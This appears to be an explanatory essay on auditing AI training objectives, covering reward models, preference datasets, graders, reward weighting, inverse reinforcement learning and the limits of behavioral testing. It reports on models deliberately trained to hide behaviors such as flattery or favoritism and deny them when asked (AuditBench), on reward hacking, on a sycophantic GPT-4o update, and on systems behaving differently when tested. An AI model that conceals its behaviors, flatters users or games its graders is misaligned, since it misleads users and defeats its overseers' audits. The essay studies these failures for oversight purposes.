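# Auditing AI Objectives: Inspecting Reward Functions, Preference Data and Optimization Targets

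## What a training objective is made of

An AI audit is a structured check on an AI system, meant to find risks or to establish whether the system meets some standard. Auditors mostly send the system requests and judge its responses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes outside evaluations so far as mostly tests run through external interfaces before release. Training shaped the behavior being tested: the developer scored many outputs and adjusted the model to produce more of what scored well. Should overseers inspect what a developer trained a system to do, or only what the system does?

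A *behavioral audit* gives a model inputs and judges its outputs. An *objective audit* inspects the *training objective*, which here means everything that determines which outputs training makes more likely. To test for flattery, a behavioral auditor might send a chatbot a hundred bad business plans and count how many it praises. An objective auditor would check the training records to see whether the people and programs that scored the chatbot's answers gave higher marks for praise.

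A chat model's training objective has several parts and can't be read as a single formula. NVIDIA's model Nemotron 3 Nano is a useful example. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes its training in unusual detail, and NVIDIA released most of the training data. The model is small, and NVIDIA's later models have more elaborate training pipelines, but its training includes all the basic parts.

### Written intentions and examples

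Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection (25 trillion word fragments in Nano's case). The pretrained model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Developers then shape it into an assistant in post-training, starting from some idea of how it should behave. They may publish part of that idea in a model specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec.

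When a company buys human judgments from a data vendor, the two agree on detailed instructions for every task. Outsiders normally don't see these instructions, according to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, part of a course on post-training. OpenAI published one such set in 2022 and later deleted it, but Lambert recovered a copy.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, so choosing the examples already means choosing what behavior to encourage. Nano trained on more than 18 million examples, many written by other AI models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that NVIDIA's engineers paired prompts about self-harm with templates that encourage people to use suicide prevention helplines. The engineers also noticed that some of the models writing the examples occasionally produced nationalistic narratives, so they deleted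 responses with phrases like "our nation" or "our party". An auditor who received only the cleaned dataset would have no way to know about that rule.

### Preference data and the reward model

Many requests, such as one for a condolence letter, have no correct answer to imitate. Developers handle these cases with *preference data*, which records which of two or more responses a person or a model judged better. For example, a judge might pick the kinder of two letters. This approach relies on judging a response being easier than writing one.

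*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a related family of models and a dataset of 82,000 pairs of responses. About 40,000 come from a collection called HelpSteer3, where each pair has a score from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Some of the other pairs don't record anyone's opinion. The builders made them by getting a strong model to write a bad response, for example by giving it a slightly off-topic prompt, and pairing it with a good response from a weaker model. Lambert points out that design choices such as the number of points on the scale and the option of a tie also change the data collected from human labelers.

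Comparisons alone cannot steer the next stage of training, which needs a number for each response. A *reward model* supplies it. This is a second AI model, trained on preference data to score responses. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores goes back to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a labeler would pick A is 73%. Training then compares this prediction with the recorded choice. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, which is about 0.31 if the labeler picked A and about 1.31 if the labeler picked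 B. Reducing the penalty over many pairs makes the scores agree better with the labels.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 12 and 11 yield the same 73%. An auditor who sees that a worrying response scored 2 therefore learns very little until they see the alternatives' scores. Each score also combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length with whatever the labelers' culture and the labeling interface contributed.

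For Nano, NVIDIA used a newer type of reward model, called a generative reward model. Its engineers trained a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba to write out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then give each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6. They chose this type because several studies had found that it generalizes better than Bradley-Terry models and reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its developer wanted. *Nemotron 3 Nano* gives the formula for the reward model's own training objective. Each point of error in a helpfulness or ranking score reduced the reward by one point, and breaking the required output format reduced it by ten.

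### Other graders

Reward models are only one source of scores. A *grader* is any program, rubric or model that scores an output on a task, and Nano's training used many graders. For programming problems, a program ran the model's code against up to 50 tests. For simulated office work with 26 tools and five databases, a program compared the final state of the databases with the correct state. For questions about long documents, another AI model judged the answers.

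NVIDIA used one of these graders to train Nano to summarize documents in a strict data format. The grader rewarded any output that matched the format exactly. "For simplicity," the engineers added no reward for the content, so a false summary in the right format earned the full reward in that exercise. Other parts of the training may well have made up for this, but an auditor can find the gap by reading a couple of sentences of documentation, whereas a tester working from outside could spend a long time finding it.

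Open-ended tasks are often scored with a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a version in which each prompt has its own criteria, with positive weights for things the response should do and negative weights for things it should avoid. The weighted results combine into one score between 0 and 1. A rubric makes the scoring readable, but the score depends heavily on the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes.

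Developers do not necessarily write these tasks themselves. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training a later NVIDIA model on five sets of tasks from the vendor Surge AI, one set at a time. On one office-automation test, training on the tool-use set reduced the share of tasks in which the model never opened the inbox or the Slack messages from 74.3% to 41.2%.

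### The weighted sum

A training run usually combines several *reward signals*, each of them one source of scores. In the simplest scheme the developer multiplies each signal by a weight and adds up the results:

R = Σ wᵢrᵢ = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

The weights determine what happens when the signals conflict. For example, when NVIDIA trained Nano on the reward model's scores alone, Nano's responses grew rapidly longer, mostly in the reasoning before the answer. The engineers added two signals for brevity, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, each with a weight of 0.5. Each signal compares the lengths of different responses to the same prompt, and the shortest scores one unit more than the longest.

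The 0.5 can change which response wins. Suppose one response has a base reward of 4.0 but the longest reasoning and answer in its group, and another has a base reward of 3.2 but the shortest reasoning and answer. If the average length signal is halfway between the extremes, the first response ends with 4.0 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 3.5 and the second with 3.2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 3.7, so the less helpful response wins. Brevity can outweigh up to one full point of helpfulness on a five-point scale, even before bonuses. A response that ranks in roughly the top fifth for quality gets a further 0.5 if its reasoning is the shortest and another 0.5 if its answer is the shortest. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that verbosity fell 30% with no loss of accuracy, so the trade may have been a good one, but choosing these few numbers was still a decision about what users get.

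Developers also set weights indirectly, through how they assign prompts to graders and how many prompts of each type they include. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) explains that for Nemotron 3.5 Super, the model in the Surge AI experiment, NVIDIA sent each prompt to the grader for its type. On a coding prompt, the reward model's weight was in effect zero. Each grader's overall influence then depended on how many prompts of its type the engineers put into the mix.

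NVIDIA also trained several specialist copies of that model, called teachers, and trained the final model to match their word-by-word probabilities. In the first round of this merging, 35% of prompts went to the teacher for agent tasks, 25% to the reasoning teacher, 20% to the one trained on human preferences, 15% to the one for visual tools, and 5% to a frozen copy of the starting model. These percentages work much like the wᵢ in the formula, but the merging step used no grader, so the graders' influence reached the final model indirectly, through the teachers.

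### Reinforcement learning and the choice of what ships

*Reinforcement learning* is the stage that uses the scores to train the model. At each step of Nano's training, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The graders scored the responses, and the training program adjusted the model to make the higher-scoring responses to each prompt more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. The model's learned goal, which is what it ends up pursuing after training, may differ from what the scores rewarded.

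Training produces many candidates, including saved copies from different points in a run and whole runs with different settings, and the developer still has to choose among them. NVIDIA picked several of the specialist teachers for Nemotron 3.5 Super by their scores on public benchmarks. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI uses automated tests, safety evaluations and hands-on checks by experts, followed by an A/B test. In the A/B test, a small share of users gets the candidate, and OpenAI compares thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

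These selection metrics are as much a part of the training objective as any reward signal. If a company builds ten candidates and ships the one that users rate highest, it has optimized for user ratings, even if the reward formula didn't include them. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that a new version of GPT-4o behaved slightly oddly, but the A/B results looked good and OpenAI shipped it. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered users.

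### Where an auditor would look

No single file contains the objective of a modern chat model. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained more than ten teachers, each through its own pipeline, and hired data vendors for some of the hardest examples. NVIDIA also used other companies' models to train Nemotron 3.5 Super. A DeepSeek model judged mathematics and science answers, and a response from Google's Gemma served as the fixed comparison for chat. Companies divide the work differently, so the middle column below is a guess at a typical arrangement.

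| Stage | Likely holder | What an auditor could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Written intentions | Policy staff | The model specification, internal versions included; labeler instructions; response policies for sensitive topics |
| Example responses | Data team, vendors | The examples and their shares of the mix; which models wrote them; the filtering rules |
| Preference data | Data team, vendors | The pairs and labels; who the labelers were; the labeling interface; discarded batches |
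| Reward model | Reward-modeling team | The model itself, to run on responses of the auditor's choosing; its own training formula |
| Other graders | Task builders, vendors | Grader code, rubrics and instructions to AI judges; a sample of scored outputs |
| Weights | Training team | The reward formula with its numbers; the share of prompts for each task; changes made mid-run |
| Reinforcement learning | Training team | Logs of each reward signal over time; the highest-scoring outputs |
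| Selection | Product team, executives | Benchmarks and A/B metrics; results for rejected candidates; the record of the launch decision |

Almost none of this is visible to someone who can only use the finished model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies the kinds of access an auditor might have. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and analyze outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's parameters (also called weights, but unrelated to reward weights), observe the activity inside the network as it runs, and train the model further. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the internals. Outside-the-box access concerns the development process and can include source code, documentation, training data, training settings and internal test results.

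An objective audit needs the last kind, outside-the-box access, because preference data is training data, graders are largely source code, and reward weights are training settings. White-box access is no substitute. For example, someone with all the parameters of Nemotron 3 Nano but nothing else would have no record of the 0.5 that NVIDIA placed on short answers. The kinds of access overlap in one place, because a reward model is itself an AI model, and an auditor who obtains it can test its outputs or study its internals. Outside-the-box access can range from a short public summary to the complete records.

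Research on how much access auditors need has focused on the first two kinds. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how an auditor's success changes with deeper access, more queries and more computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, but access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another. The experiments compared levels of access ranging from a model's outputs to its innermost layers, but did not include access to the training records.

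Developers have begun to give outsiders somewhat more access to those records. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving independent evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. The same month, more than a hundred researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for such evaluators to assess companies' training practices as well as their systems.

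Apollo, which tests AI models for covert disobedience, then announced a four-month project with a team of six inside OpenAI. The plan in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes both sorts of audit. The team will examine whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls and, separately, whether tests can bring out such behavior. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and three other assessors but judged that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

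## What tests of behavior can and cannot show about an objective

An auditor without access to the training records might try to infer the objective from behavior. Reinforcement learning produces behavior from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action or outcome. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out three ways to infer a reward function from behavior. They also described the main obstacle, which is that many reward functions fit the same behavior. For example, a reward function that is always zero fits any behavior, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another. More data does not solve the problem, because even perfect information about an agent's optimal behavior is not enough to recover its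 reward function, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Researchers call a reward function that cannot be recovered from behavior *non-identifiable*.

### Two rewards that pass the same tests

Suppose an agent in a maze can walk to one of two places, x or y, and the trial ends when it arrives. Each step shrinks the reward by a fifth, so the agent has a reason to hurry. Reward functions A and B both give 10 for reaching x, but A gives nothing for reaching y and B gives 4.

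In the tester's mazes, x is at most four steps farther away than y. Four extra steps reduce the 10 to 10 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 4.1, which is still more than 4, so the agent always goes to x under either function. Then someone puts the agent in a maze where x is 11 steps away and y is 4 steps away.

| | Hardest test maze | New maze |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to x and to y | 6 and 2 | 11 and 4 |
| Value of going to x | 10 × 0.8⁶ ≈ 2.62 | 10 × 0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.86 |
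| Value of going to y under A | 0 | 0 |
| Value of going to y under B | 4 × 0.8² = 2.56 | 4 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 1.64 |
| Choice under A | x | x |
| Choice under B | x | **y** |

A single maze of the right kind reveals the difference, while ten thousand more like the tester's would not have. Amin and Singh (2016) use a similar example in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to separate harmless ambiguity from ambiguity that matters. Doubling every reward is harmless because it changes no choice in any maze. Whether y is worth anything does affect choices in some mazes, so a tester can find out by choosing better tests.

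Amin and Singh proved that a tester with complete control over the environment can answer all such questions. The tester first finds the best and worst places by offering the agent choices between pairs. For every other place, the tester then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best place and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches. The odds at which it switches give the value of the place. One environment can hold many of these choices at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of places.

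A tester with less control learns much less. Amin and Singh simulated a grid of 100 squares in which one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. Even the best method that used behavior from a single maze had an error of more than 5 points. The proof also assumes that the agent always acts optimally and that the tester can list everything the agent might value, which nobody can do for a chat model.

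### Differences that never show, and differences that wait

Some changes to a reward function have no effect on optimal behavior in any environment. The best-known case is potential-based shaping, in which a programmer adds an extra reward for moving between situations:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here R is the original reward, s is the current situation and s′ is the next one. The discount factor γ (0.8 in the maze) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each situation, as long as it is zero where the task ends.

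A robot can go from its dock to the exit directly or through a hallway. The programmer sets the discount factor γ to 0.9 and the potential Φ to 2 for the dock, 5 for the hallway and 0 for the exit. Entering the hallway earns a bonus of 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. Moving from the hallway to the exit brings a penalty of 5, discounted to 4.5 because it comes one step later. Shaping therefore adds 2.5 − 4.5 = −2 to the hallway route's total reward. It adds 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 to the direct route's total as well. The hallway's potential cancels out, so whichever route was better before shaping is still better.

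*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that adding reward in this way leaves the optimal behavior unchanged for any potential. Apart from rescaling, no other kind of added reward has this guarantee without further assumptions about the environment. A plain bonus of 2.5 for entering the hallway, for example, might lead the robot to walk in and out all day.

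Shaping can also mislead an auditor who reads the robot's code, because the auditor may see a reward for entering the hallway and report an incentive that has no effect on the robot's best route. For a chat model that gives one response per prompt, the formula just adds the same number to the score of every response to a given prompt, so their ranking doesn't change.

But the guarantee covers only optimal behavior, and training usually stops before reaching it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. Two runs that would eventually reach the same behavior could therefore still differ when the developer stops training.

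Other differences between reward functions affect behavior only when circumstances change. Suppose an action leads to outcome G or outcome H with equal probability. Under one reward function, both outcomes are worth 4. Under another, G is worth 8 and H is worth 0. The action is worth 4 on average under either function, so an agent with a safe alternative worth 5 chooses the alternative in every test. If G comes up 90% of the time after release, the action is still worth 4 under the first function but 7.2 under the second, and an agent with the second function switches to it.

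Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). If rewards depend on the outcome as well as the action, and the odds change for enough actions, a reward function inferred in the old environment can be almost arbitrarily wrong in the new one. But they also point out that when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same results in a given application, there is no need to know which one is correct.

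### Inferring a language model's objective

Tests of behavior show somewhat more about a language model's objective than about that of the agent in the maze, because the model picks its responses at random, with some more likely than others. If an agent picks better options more often, how often it picks its second choice shows how close that option is to its first. Skalse and colleagues proved that even with this extra information, behavior cannot distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it, or from another reward that matches it only on average.

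In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026) try to measure and reduce the ambiguity. They trained open models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. For each prompt, they collected one short continuation from the trained model and one from the original. They then used their method to try to recover the reward from these pairs.

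The method gives each text o a reward R(o) = θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is a list of numbers that represents the text and θ is a list of weights. It treats the trained model's continuation as the preferred one and applies the Bradley-Terry formula, as an ordinary reward model would. Most inverse reinforcement learning would return the single θ that fits best. Bou and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule to estimate how plausible each possible θ is:

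p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) × p(θ)

The last term is the belief before seeing any data, and the term before it measures how well θ explains the pairs. The result is a distribution over reward functions. A wide distribution means that many objectives still fit the pairs. The researchers split the pairs into five batches and used the distribution from each batch as the starting belief for the next.

On the toxicity task, the inferred reward scored the right continuation higher in 75% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Guessing would give 50%. A similar experiment on helpfulness gave about 73% for both models.

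These accuracy figures were a poor measure of how much ambiguity remained. For the smaller model, accuracy was 76% when fitting in one round and 75% in five, but the log-determinant, a logarithmic measure of the distribution's volume, fell from −196 to −897. Part of that drop may come from approximations in the method, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the data arrive together or in batches.

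A more practical test was to train the original model on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first batch alone, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later batches, it stayed coherent and its toxicity fell about as much as with the real classifier. An auditor who stopped after one batch would have inferred a reward function that rewarded incoherent text.

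Bou and colleagues also inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect which outputs came from those prompts. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks an output from an altered prompt above one from an unaltered prompt. Uncertainty about the inferred reward scored 0.86 to 0.88, while a toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58, barely better than guessing. The classifier is a weak baseline, since it wasn't built to detect odd keywords.

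The exercise was easier than a real audit because the researchers had the model from before the training and knew the right answer. They also searched only among simple weighted sums, using continuations about 20 word fragments long. A narrow distribution over those sums provides no evidence about an objective that affects only long conversations.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues study decisions under uncertainty. They ask a model how likely each possibility is and what it would decide, then find the cost function that best explains its decisions. They can then check whether the model describes its own priorities correctly. This kind of inference is about the goal the model learned, not the objective it was trained on.

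### How often an auditor finds a hidden behavior

Most behavioral auditors look directly for bad behavior rather than trying to reconstruct a reward function. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They built 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained all of them not to admit the behavior when asked. The behaviors included constant flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

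The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each target, wrote up to 25,000 tokens (word fragments) of its own and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if another AI model judged that at least one guess matched the hidden behavior. The researchers tried 13 sets of tools, running each set 16 times on each target.

The agent succeeded in about 37% of runs with ordinary chat alone, according to the March 2026 announcement, or 35.5% in Sheshadri and colleagues' revised paper. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, such as ones that make the target continue a piece of raw text. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

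The agent more easily found behaviors that came up often. If a model flatters everyone, the flattery shows up in any conversation, but the agent rarely caught the favoritism toward Anthropic's researchers through chat because it had no reason to pose as a researcher. Another tool made the target model write the user's side of a conversation. The target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and with this clue the agent identified the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

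That clue was a trace of the training data. None of the 13 sets of tools included the data or any rewards, so AuditBench does not measure how much access to them would help. Adding that access to this benchmark would not settle the question, because the researchers taught each behavior on purpose, with thousands of examples or documents about it, and an auditor who opened those files would see the answer almost at once. In a commercial model, a bad behavior may instead come from a slight, unintended bias across millions of examples.

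More information did not always help the agent. It did worse than with chat alone, at 30.9%, when it also had summaries of another auditing program's conversations with the target. It spent many of its questions on ideas from the summaries and missed behaviors it would otherwise have found. Tools that read the network's internal activity also did worse than the best prompting tools. An auditor with many training records could be distracted in the same way.

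### The case for overseeing behavior alone

One argument for judging an AI system by its behavior is that it harms people through what it does. On this view, an overseer should set a standard for conduct, test whether the system meets it, and let the developer choose how to meet it. A driving examiner works the same way, checking that a candidate stops at red lights without asking whether the candidate cares about pedestrians or fears a fine.

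Testing also requires less trust in the developer, who supplies the training records and may leave something out or hand over the files for a different model. A test is run on the system itself, and a second tester can repeat it. Testing also works when no usable records exist, and it allows comparisons between companies with very different training methods.

Behavioral tests can give statistical guarantees without any theory of the model's goals. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 requests at random from real use and finds no harmful responses. If the true rate of harmful responses were one in a thousand, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand, a bound that reading a reward formula does not provide.

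A difference in rewards that never affects behavior may not matter. For example, potential-based shaping changes the rewards but provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged. An overseer who demanded changes to every suspicious term in a reward function would sometimes force a developer to fix something harmless.

I think this last argument is right as far as it goes, but a tester can only observe that a difference hasn't appeared yet, not that it never will.

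A driver who fears fines and a driver who cares about pedestrians pass the same test, but they may drive differently on an empty road with no police.

The case for testing behavior alone is therefore convincing when the tests resemble real use, the tester can recognize a bad response, and the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. A program that sorts mail by postcode meets all three conditions, but any of them can fail for a chat model.

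Tests of behavior can easily miss rare harms. If a tester samples about 3,000 responses at random and finds no harmful ones, they can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below one in a thousand. To be as confident that it is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million responses with no harmful ones. At a rate of one in a million, a service that answers a billion requests a day would produce a thousand harmful responses a day. Random sampling also covers only the requests people make now, and a real sample of those usually has to come from the developer, so testers have to place some trust in the developer.

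Testers can miss a problem when each response looks acceptable on its own. A slight tilt toward one country's interests may be visible only across hundreds of answers. The GPT-4o update that made the model flattering passed OpenAI's tests. Tests also fail when a system behaves differently while being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software detected an emissions test and made them run cleanly.

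Inspecting the objective has its own requirements. The records must be complete and belong to the model in use, the auditor must be able to find the relevant part, and that part must have influenced the finished model. Even then, the auditor has found only an incentive and must still test how it affected the model. For example, NVIDIA's grader for formatted summaries gave no reward for accurate content, so an auditor who reads this knows to test whether the model's summaries are accurate.

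## Auditing preference data

An auditor with access to a preference dataset can start by reading it. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) did this with HH-RLHF, a set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022. They labeled about 4,200 conversations from the harmlessness part by hand. Each conversation ended with the response that a crowdworker had judged the less harmful of two. Only 11.8% of these responses were acceptable, meaning the model refused or explained what was wrong with the request. In another 44.5%, the model failed, for example by repeating the question or printing a string of symbols. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were chosen because the alternative was worse.

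That reading covered only a tenth of one part of one dataset. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) automates the work and doesn't require the auditor to decide in advance what to look for.

### From pairs of responses to readable features

The method starts with two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. An embedding model converts each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting B's list from A's gives a numerical description of how the responses differ, but a reader can't interpret the individual numbers.

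A *sparse autoencoder* makes the difference readable. It is a small neural network that learns a set of recurring patterns and rebuilds each difference from a few of them:

e(A) − e(B) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Here e(A) and e(B) are the two lists of numbers, each d is a pattern the network learned from the whole dataset, and each z is the amount of that pattern in this particular pair. Movva and colleagues used 32 patterns and limited the average pair to about four nonzero z values. With so few patterns per pair, the network does best if each one captures a common difference, such as one response using emojis and the other not. The z for emojis is positive if A uses more of them, negative if B does, and zero if they use the same amount.

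To describe each pattern, or feature, the researchers showed a language model five pairs in which the feature was strong and asked it what distinguished the responses. To check the description, they had another model judge which response fit it better in each of 300 other pairs. They kept the feature only if these judgments correlated significantly with the z values.

The last step brings in the annotators' choices, with a separate regression for each feature j:

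P(A chosen) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

Here σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula, ℓ is the difference in word count, and the regression estimates α, βⱼ and γ. The researchers measure both zⱼ and ℓ in standard deviations. If α is zero, the responses are equally long and βⱼ is −0.5, then an increase of one standard deviation in the feature lowers A's chance of winning from 50% to 38%. The regression includes length because annotators often favor longer responses. Without the length term, bulleted lists might get credit for the extra words that tend to come with them.

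### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish *measurable preferences*, the ways in which the paired responses differ, from *expressed preferences*, the differences that predict what annotators chose. If every response in a dataset takes a secular view of grief, an auditor will find no preference for religious responses, even if the annotators would have preferred them.

How the responses in a preference dataset differ depends on where they come from. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models working independently, and they differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages at all. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses at once with instructions to express diverse values. Those responses differ in substance, for example in whether they recommend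 luxury or budget options.

An auditor can identify which preferences a dataset can measure before anyone labels a pair, when it is still easy to add missing kinds of response. An earlier audit method, *Value Imprint* (2024), classified the values in public datasets and found many information-seeking values but relatively few prosocial or pro-democratic ones. However, how often a value appears doesn't show whether annotators rewarded it.

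### What annotators chose in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven public datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. They report each effect as a gap in win rates. An effect of +19 means that when two responses are equally long and only one has the feature, that one wins 19 percentage points more often than the other.

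| Dataset | Source of the choices | A feature that helped | A feature that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Users of a site for comparing chatbots | Headings, lists and bold text, +19 | Refusing the request, −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question, +7 | Engaging with violent or illegal requests, −14 |
| PRISM | Annotators discussing contentious topics | Neutral, formal tone, +9 | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics, −14 |
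| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | Concrete, practical suggestions, +36 | Prose instead of lists, −48 |
| Reddit | Upvotes on users' comments | Long explanation or personal anecdote, +29 | Brief reply without substance, −12 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | A dataset about safety | Definite answer instead of hedging or refusing, +9 | Fulfilling a harmful request, −34 |
| Tulu 3 | A mixture of other datasets | Fulfilling requests that break content guidelines, +10 | Short, minimal response, −34 |

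The datasets conflict most seriously over harmful requests. Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs with the strongest refusals and found that the refusals were usually justified, but users overwhelmingly picked the other response, which was often toxic. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers tended to prefer the refusal.

Developers often combine datasets like these. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on equal numbers of pairs about harmful requests from LMArena and HH-RLHF. The gap of −31 in LMArena means that refusals win about 34.5% of the time there. The same arithmetic gives about 57% for HH-RLHF, so refusals win about 46% of the time in the mixture. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model would score refusals 0.17 lower. It would score them 0.64 lower if trained on LMArena alone and 0.28 higher if trained on HH-RLHF alone. Refusals score higher only if the mixture has more than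 about 2.2 HH-RLHF pairs for every LMArena pair, so an engineer who chooses the proportions to improve chat quality also determines whether the reward model favors refusing harmful requests.

The actual result could be more complicated, because the two features cover somewhat different requests and a reward model might learn to tell the two kinds of conversation apart. It could then score refusals highly on prompts that read like a crowdworker's and poorly on prompts that read like an LMArena user's.

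Movva and colleagues also tested a way to repair the data. They trained a small reward model on LMArena's choices and tested it on the safety questions from RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. It scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe responses. They then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained the reward model again. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, while its scores on other abilities stayed within the margin of error. The retrained model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The experiment did not include training a chatbot on the reward model's scores, so it provides no direct evidence about how such a chatbot would behave.

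LMArena also uses its users' choices to rank chatbots publicly. After the same 1,000 swaps, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the ranking's scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. A company that uses this ranking to decide which candidate model to release selects for compliance with harmful requests, even if it never trains on the data.

### How much the features explain

To see how much the features miss, Movva and colleagues used them to predict annotators' choices and compared the results with those of an ordinary reward model, which predicts well but doesn't explain its predictions. They measured AUC, the chance that a predictor gives response A better odds in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that B won. Guessing scores 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over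 guessing.

The share ranged from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF. An auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the LMArena feature list includes most of what drives a reward model trained on that dataset, but the HH-RLHF list leaves out most of what drives a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. A model can also pick up some traits from data that looks innocuous, and a list of readable features would not reveal them.

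The features seem to reflect annotators' actual reasons at least some of the time. Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose a response, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the features active in the pair, compared with 33% when features were picked at random from the inactive ones. Of the sparse autoencoder's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of 50 for *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier method that asks a language model to propose principles behind the choices. The earlier method also missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe responses.

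A feature that predicts annotators' choices may not have caused them. In Community Alignment, responses that mentioned environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. The annotators probably disliked the mentions because they were irrelevant. In one pair, the user asked for help building a website, and the losing response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to penalize sustainability in general, even for users who ask about it, so the auditor should report the correlation whatever its cause.

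Short descriptions also lose detail. On Reddit, a feature described as a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote had an effect of +29, while one described as detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations had an effect of −10. The descriptions must leave out some difference between the two features, and an auditor would have to read the underlying pairs to find it.

### From the data to the trained model

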